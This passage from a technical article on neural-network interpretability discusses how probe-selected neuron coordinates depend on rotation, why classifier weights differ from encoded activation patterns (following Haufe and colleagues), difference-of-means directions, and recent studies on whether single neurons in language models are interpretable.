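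A probe on such coordinates can still detect the concept, and the list of coordinates it selects can stay stable when the texts are resampled. But resampling doesn't change the coordinate system, so a stable list is no evidence that the coordinates are natural units. A rotated copy of the network could give the same outputs and a completely different list. A simple check is to rotate each layer's activations at random, repeat the selection and compare the accuracy for the same number of coordinates. If the original coordinates do no better, there is little reason to interpret them one by one.

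Coordinates also don't keep their roles from one training run to the next. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of a 70-million-parameter model trained from different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant would, but after a single rotation of the activations it did almost as well as on its own copy. McCann concludes that the copies differ by a uniformly random rotation, based on the rotation's distance from the identity and its eigenvalues. Both statistics would look almost the same if the copies differed only by a shuffle of coordinates and some sign flips. In that case each coordinate would still have a counterpart in the other copy, which is not true of a general rotation. The individual entries of the rotation matrix would distinguish the two cases.

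### Classifier weights and encoded patterns

A researcher can look for one direction that represents the concept instead of selecting coordinates. The weight vector of a linear classifier is one candidate, but it may not point along the direction in which the network encodes the concept, because the weights depend on the correlations among all the coordinates.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two measurement channels. The first contains the signal of interest $s$ plus a strong disturbance $d$, such as a heartbeat, and the second contains only the disturbance:

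$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d.$$

The best classifier computes $x_1-x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. Its weights are (1, −1), so the channel with no signal gets as much weight as the one with the signal.

Selecting the right variables doesn't avoid this. $x_2$ adds information about $s$ once $x_1$ is known, so it belongs to the support, and a perfect lasso or knockoff test would select it. The same could happen with a neuron that responds only to answer length, if the probe uses it to correct other neurons for length.

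To find out where the signal is, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights $w$ into what they call an activation pattern. For a single classifier with output $\hat s=w^\top x$, the pattern is

$$a=\frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top\Sigma w},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Each entry is the covariance of one channel with the classifier's output, divided by the variance of that output. If $s$ and $d$ are independent with variances 1 and 4, then

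$$\Sigma w=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of the output is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows the signal in the first channel only.

Another simulation used 64 channels with a known pattern. The weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44, those of a lasso-penalised one at 0.65 and those of a ridge-penalised one at 0.76. After the correction, all three correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The corrected patterns also varied much less between simulated datasets than the weights did.

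Sparse weights therefore don't imply a sparse pattern, or the reverse. A probe may need only three neurons to detect a concept that affects thousands, or many weights to cancel disturbances when the concept affects only one. Haufe and colleagues suggest applying the lasso penalty to the pattern instead. With one signal, this means soft-thresholding each channel's covariance with the signal separately, so correlations among the channels no longer affect the selection. However, it also keeps any channel that merely correlates with the concept. In the earlier example, the irrelevant $x_3$ would rank first because its covariance with the response was 3.6, compared with 3 for each relevant predictor.

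### Difference of means

For a yes-or-no concept, a simpler way to get a pattern is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the difference is (3, 0). Because the channels are correlated within each class, the best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), even though the second channel has the same average in both classes. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

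The classifier is therefore better at detecting the concept, while the difference of means better describes how activations change with it. This distinction may explain why Antverg and Belinkov found that difference in means was usually the weakest ranking for probing but the best for changing multilingual BERT's output. Correcting the weights of a least-squares classifier gives exactly the direction of the difference of means. This direction rotates with the data, so it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, although a list of its largest entries does.

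A difference of means includes everything that differs between the two groups of texts. If the false answers in a dataset are longer than the true ones, the difference of means will partly be a direction for length. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their correction can't separate correlated signals either.

Many directions can also predict the same concept. In their second example, the weights (1, 0) and (1, 2) are 63 degrees apart, and both separate the classes well. The same happened with a language model in the BERT study, where the full probe lost little accuracy when the researchers fixed the lasso's selected neurons at their average values. Fixing those neurons has the same effect as setting their weights to zero and adding a constant, which gives a second direction that predicted almost as well.

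Two such directions can be very different. If activations barely vary along some direction $v$ perpendicular to a classifier's weights, adding a multiple of $v$ twice as long as the weight vector hardly changes any prediction, but the new weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the old ones. The corrected patterns would be almost identical, because multiplying by Σ nearly removes $v$. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a probe has found *the* direction for a concept, and two probes with different weights haven't necessarily detected different things.

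### The return to neurons

Several studies from late 2026 dispute the view that single neurons are too hard to interpret.

A neuron's "poles" are the positive and negative sides of its activation. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Between 2% and 4% of poles are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

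Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it added the name "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

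This test checks only whether a neuron has several roles at once, so a neuron with one role in legal texts and another in recipes would pass. This matters for selection because a regression on both kinds of text would combine the two roles in one column. Tigges and colleagues address this more directly by grouping the circuits each neuron takes part in. In a newer Qwen model, most neurons had a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero for each input raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

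That result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, far more than the 7.8% in the original experiment. The share fell with size, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. These neurons support all of a model's predictions, and a single concept may involve far fewer. A neuron can also be easy to interpret without belonging to a small set.

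*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an old image model, principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. This may not apply to newer networks. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, another old image model. But Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and found that at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

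### What this would change for selection

If these studies are right, the choice of coordinates is largely settled for feed-forward layers. Researchers could run the lasso on neurons without first training a dictionary, which would avoid the encoder's errors and the differences between autoencoder runs. Cammarata's results also suggest giving each neuron two columns, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones, because the two can have different functions. A single coefficient on the signed activation forces them to have opposite effects on the prediction, while CETT scores force them to have the same effect because they drop the sign.

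Neurons that detect a behaviour well may not be the ones that control it. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by reading what activates them and what they add to the output, without labelled examples. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but they steered models about as well as trained methods. This fits Haufe and colleagues' distinction, since a trained classifier can also use neurons unrelated to harm to cancel disturbances, and steering doesn't require this cancelling.

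Correlation among neurons would remain a problem. In the audit of hallucination neurons, most of the neurons the lasso selected had a close correlate that it left out, and being easy to interpret wouldn't make them less correlated. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. A lasso could select a few of them and leave out others that matter as much.

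Readable neurons make some errors easier to notice. If a list of hallucination neurons included the one that adds "John", a researcher might suspect that the trivia questions about people named John happened to be hard. But if the lasso chose between two neurons that both respond to obscure names, their descriptions would be nearly the same, and the researcher would have to switch each one off to find out which the model uses.
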